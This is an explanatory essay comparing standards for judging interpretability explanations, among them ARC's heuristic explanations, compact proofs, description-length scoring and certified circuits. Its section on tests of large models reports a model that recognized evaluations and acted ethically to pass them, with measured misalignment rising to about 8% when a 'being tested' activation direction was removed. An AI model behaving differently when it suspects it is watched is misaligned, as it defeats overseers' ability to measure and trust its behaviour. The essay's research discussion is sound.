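ARC hoped to find a way of scoring explanations and then let an automated search use a fixed share of the training compute to improve the score as much as possible. Matolcsi objects that the search could waste this compute. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But to find such connections, the search would have to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and it might run out of compute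 before it reached anything dangerous.

Models that use outside tools raise a related problem. If a model answers questions by searching the internet, the explanation for its accuracy has to include what is on the internet.

ARC usually answers, as it does for rare outputs, that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi doubts that this helps with a question such as how likely ChatGPT is to end a long reply with "I want to kill you" when the prompt is ten random words. A reply could reach that ending in countless ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability.

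In an earlier discussion of the no-coincidence conjecture, ARC had said that an explanation would learn that "Obama" follows "Barack", just as the network does. One of several replies to Matolcsi's posts, from a defender of ARC's approach, extended this idea. The defender argued that training already determines which facts to memorize and which to derive from something more general, without anybody drawing a line, so a good scoring rule for explanations could make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training only has to improve performance, whereas the search for explanations has to uncover deception even when this doesn't improve performance and makes nothing simpler.

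An ARC researcher first suggested that a formal framework for explaining networks would be valuable even without the applications Matolcsi had criticized. Matolcsi asked for a use that didn't depend on solving the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid that problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

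The only exception they had thought of was estimating how often a precisely defined catastrophe occurs on precisely defined inputs, such as those that a second network generates from random numbers. They didn't find it compelling because, to be realistic, the second network would also have to learn from real data, and then someone would have to explain it too. The researcher still thought it easier to work out what an explanation is first, but agreed that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

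By 2026 ARC had outlined an answer for the inputs, but not for the facts stored in the weights. It builds on Winer's view that sampling is acceptable for real data. Suppose a model squares its input, and the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1. Estimating the mean from sampled inputs, then squaring it and adding 1, gives an estimate of the average output with about a third less expected squared error than averaging the squares of the samples. Winer thinks this approach often works for more complicated distributions, but says that ARC has spent very little time on it.

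### The same objections to compact proofs

Compact proofs can also be hard to find, as the largest-number study showed. Obfuscated weights would prevent someone from finding either a proof or a heuristic explanation.

Empirical regularities are in some ways less of a problem for proofs. A proof only has to establish that the weights produce "Obama" after "Barack", not explain why the two names go together. The theorem also fixes in advance what has to be proved, so researchers don't have to decide which facts need explaining. But if a network has memorized many unrelated facts, the proof probably has to check them one at a time, so it will be long even if researchers understand the network perfectly.

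Proofs are harder to apply to real-world tasks because the theorem must include an exact description of the inputs and of the right answers. The largest-number task has such a description, since every sequence is equally likely, but nobody can write one down for the questions that people will ask a chatbot. Researchers could instead prove a bound for a fixed set of test questions, though they can usually just run the model on those and count the right answers.

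## How other interpretability researchers judge explanations

Most interpretability researchers test their explanations by running the model. Many share the idea behind the formal standards, that a good explanation is both accurate and simple. But outside the groups that developed compact proofs and heuristic explanations, hardly anyone seems to score an explanation by the length of a proof or the accuracy of a mechanistic estimate.

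### The explanatory virtues framework

The clearest endorsement of compact proofs comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who asked what philosophers of science think makes one explanation better than another. They collected a list of virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions:

| Tradition | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fits the data, makes narrow predictions, is plausible in advance, and accounts for many observations together |
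| Kuhnian | Is consistent and simple, and correctly predicts things that were unknown when someone proposed it |
| Deutschian | Makes predictions that could prove it wrong, and is hard to vary, so that changing a detail spoils it |
| Nomological | Appeals to general laws |

An explanation of a neural network must also give a step-by-step causal account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues of an explanation are simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, meaning the ability to predict new things.

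Most of the virtues have a formula. For example, an explanation's ability to account for many observations together is

log P(all the observations) − sum of log P(each observation)

where the probabilities assume that the explanation is true. Suppose two coins are tossed together ten times and match every time. One explanation is that they are two ordinary coins, and another is that something makes them land the same way. Both give each single toss a probability of 1/2. But the first gives the whole record a probability of 1/2²⁰ and the second gives it 1/2¹⁰, so the second scores 10 bits and the first scores 0.

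An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(all the observations) − complexity of the explanation

Measured in bits, this is close to the total in ARC's surprise accounting with the sign reversed. The main difference is that surprise accounting is a search for the lowest total overall, while an explanation can be hard to vary even if a completely different one would score better.

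Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their list to compare compact proofs with three other methods. Clustering, which groups similar inputs and treats all inputs in a group alike, gives a testable summary but no causal account. Sparse autoencoders are models trained to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their explanations are also testable, but researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason. Circuit explanations are causal and testable, but researchers usually study each circuit separately, so the explanations rarely use the same parts for several behaviours or appeal to general laws.

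Compact proofs do well because more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. More precise explanations also give tighter bounds, and explanations without a causal mechanism generally give vacuous ones.

The comparison is uneven, because the other three methods produce explanations, while compact proofs are only used to grade them. A bound also applies only to the inputs the theorem covers, so it doesn't directly reward correct predictions about other kinds of input, even though the framework counts fruitfulness, which includes such predictions, among its three main virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models, which store so many overlapping features that the features interfere with one another. They still call compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations.

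### Tests on large models

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by putting its reconstructed activations back into the model and measuring how much of its performance the model keeps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved this score. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it learned little from these improvements because it couldn't tell what a given error meant for how useful the features were.

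The team learned more from proxy tasks, its term for practical problems on today's models that resemble the problems it expects on future ones. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. In another test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

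The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

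The best method simply derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The method did not require knowing how the model recognizes a test or how that recognition changes its behaviour.

Such a test shows whether knowledge of a model's internals helps with a problem people care about, on a model they use. No compact proof could show this, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of misaligned behaviour to put in the theorem. However, a proof covers inputs that no tester thought of. The 8% figure applies only to the situations Anthropic tested, and could partly be a side effect of the intervention. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

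### Description length as a score for features

Some researchers have borrowed the idea of scoring an explanation in bits. Researchers usually measure the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's explanation by counting the active features. In 2024, Ayonrinde and two colleagues proposed counting the bits needed to describe those features instead.

An autoencoder that looks simpler when we count features can have a longer description. Suppose one autoencoder has a dictionary of 1,024 features and describes a typical activation with 8 of them. Identifying each feature takes 10 bits and recording its strength takes another 6, so the description takes 8 × 16 = 128 bits. A second autoencoder has about a million features and needs only 7 of them for an equally accurate description. Identifying each feature now takes 20 bits and recording its strength still takes 6, so the description takes 7 × 26 =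 182 bits.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring description length gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size. It also discourages the autoencoder from splitting one useful feature into many narrow ones, and gives a unique answer where counting features would give several.

This score has no guarantee, and unlike surprise accounting, it concerns the network's activations rather than its behaviour. Some autoencoder features have little effect on what the model does next, so a dictionary could describe the activations concisely and still miss the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question how to ensure that the features are causally relevant.

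### Circuits with provable guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output scores match the full network's to within a set tolerance on every input in a given region. The region consists of a set of images and the infinitely many variants produced by changing each image by up to a small amount.

To check this, they join the full network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero, and feed both the same image. A program called a verifier then bounds how much their outputs can differ over the whole region. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove a match.

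They compared this with the same search using ordinary checks on sampled images:

| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Parts in circuit, sampled | Parts in circuit, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
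| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits all match by construction and are only slightly larger. This is strong evidence that passing an ablation test on a set of images is a poor predictor of passing on nearly identical images.

A second guarantee covers the values used for ablation. The image stays fixed, but the parts outside the circuit can take any values they could have on images in the region. This is a milder form of pessimal ablation, since it excludes values the network could never produce on those images. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test.

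Hadad and colleagues also show that it's hard to say when a circuit is as small as possible. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It adds up six parts and outputs 1 if the total is odd. One part equals x₂, two equal x₁, two are 1 when the inputs differ, and one is always 0, so the network always outputs x₂.

A circuit made of the x₂ part and both x₁ parts gives the right output, because the two x₁ parts cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it seems minimal, but removing both x₁ parts leaves the x₂ part, which works on its own. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop too early. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Under certain conditions, requiring both of their guarantees at once ensures that adding parts never breaks the circuit, although a very different circuit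 might still be smaller.

These guarantees apply to small image classifiers, and only near the chosen images. They also don't reward understanding the way compact proofs do, because the verifier has to analyse the full network and the circuit together, so the circuit adds work. The guarantees don't require anyone to say what the parts of the circuit mean.

A mathematician commenting on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised a more general difficulty with local explanations. One might divide all the relevant data into small subsets, each with a valid mechanistic explanation, and still have no explanation that covers all of it.

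*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) works with much larger models, including GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) and the image classifier ResNet-101 (about 45 million). But its guarantee is only that the circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few of the examples used to find it. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's behaviour on any region of inputs.

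Their method can be used with any algorithm for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability p, and run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a part if the results show, with high confidence, that the algorithm would select it in more than a fraction τ of such runs.

The circuit is then certain, with 99.9% confidence, to survive the following number of edits, rounded down:

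log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

For images, they usually set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. With larger sets of examples, it can cover up to 59 edits.

Leaving out the unstable parts makes the circuits smaller. When completing sentences with the right name, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small got every answer right with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits for ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model.

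Anani and colleagues take the circuits' higher accuracy as a sign that they capture the right concept. I think it counts against the circuits as explanations of the model. If a circuit is right on 95% of the images and the model is right on 78%, they must disagree on at least 17%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the circuit is right on 94% and the model on 7%, so they disagree on at least 87%. Anani and colleagues also test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

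Stability alone is also a weak requirement. An algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would pass easily.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025, researchers began to argue openly about whether the field should still try to understand networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had told Rob Wiblin in a July interview that he no longer expected this to work. According to the excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". On 1 December he announced that the team had changed its approach.

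The Google DeepMind team's best argument is that researchers who pursue full understanding can't tell whether they are making progress. The team asks about the usual score for sparse autoencoders, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It wants to judge even ambitious projects by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". It adds that large models are harder to reverse-engineer now that they rely on long chains of reasoning and outside tools. It also notes that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but considers it one bet among several.

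The formal standards measure the error in an explanation. A compact proof shows how much an approximation lowers the accuracy that can be guaranteed, and ARC compares the error of an estimate with the error of sampling that uses the same compute. But so far this is only possible for very small networks or networks with random weights, so the standards don't yet help teams that work on large models.

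Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended ambitious interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can make it "much easier to figure out what's actually going on", particularly when several hypotheses fit its behaviour. He also points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is more cautious, and calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models. When Gao and colleagues announced their results, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than a few neurons.

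The Sonnet 4.5 case supports both sides. Researchers couldn't tell from the model's behaviour in the tests whether it was well behaved or just recognized the tests, and looking inside the model helped, as Gao would expect. But a very partial understanding was enough to expose the problem, though perhaps not enough to measure it, since nobody knows whether 8% is the rate at which the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test.

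Other critics worry about which research the pragmatic approach will favor. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that "You pay interp's overhead but get judged against black-box baselines that don't". Research then survives if it beats those baselines, whether or not it leads to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

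ARC partly fits both sides. In its post on AlgZoo, ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". The approach is ambitious because ARC wants to use all the structure in a network to estimate any quantity of interest. But ARC cares more about applications, such as estimating the probability of rare failures, than about understanding for its own sake, and it expects even partial success could be useful in practice. It also criticizes other ambitious researchers for putting too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

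Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to their real goal. ARC's challenge to estimate the accuracy of a 432-parameter network gives the clear numerical feedback that pragmatic interpretability researchers ask for. Whether it meets DeepMind's criterion depends on whether a method that works on such a small network would also work on a language model.
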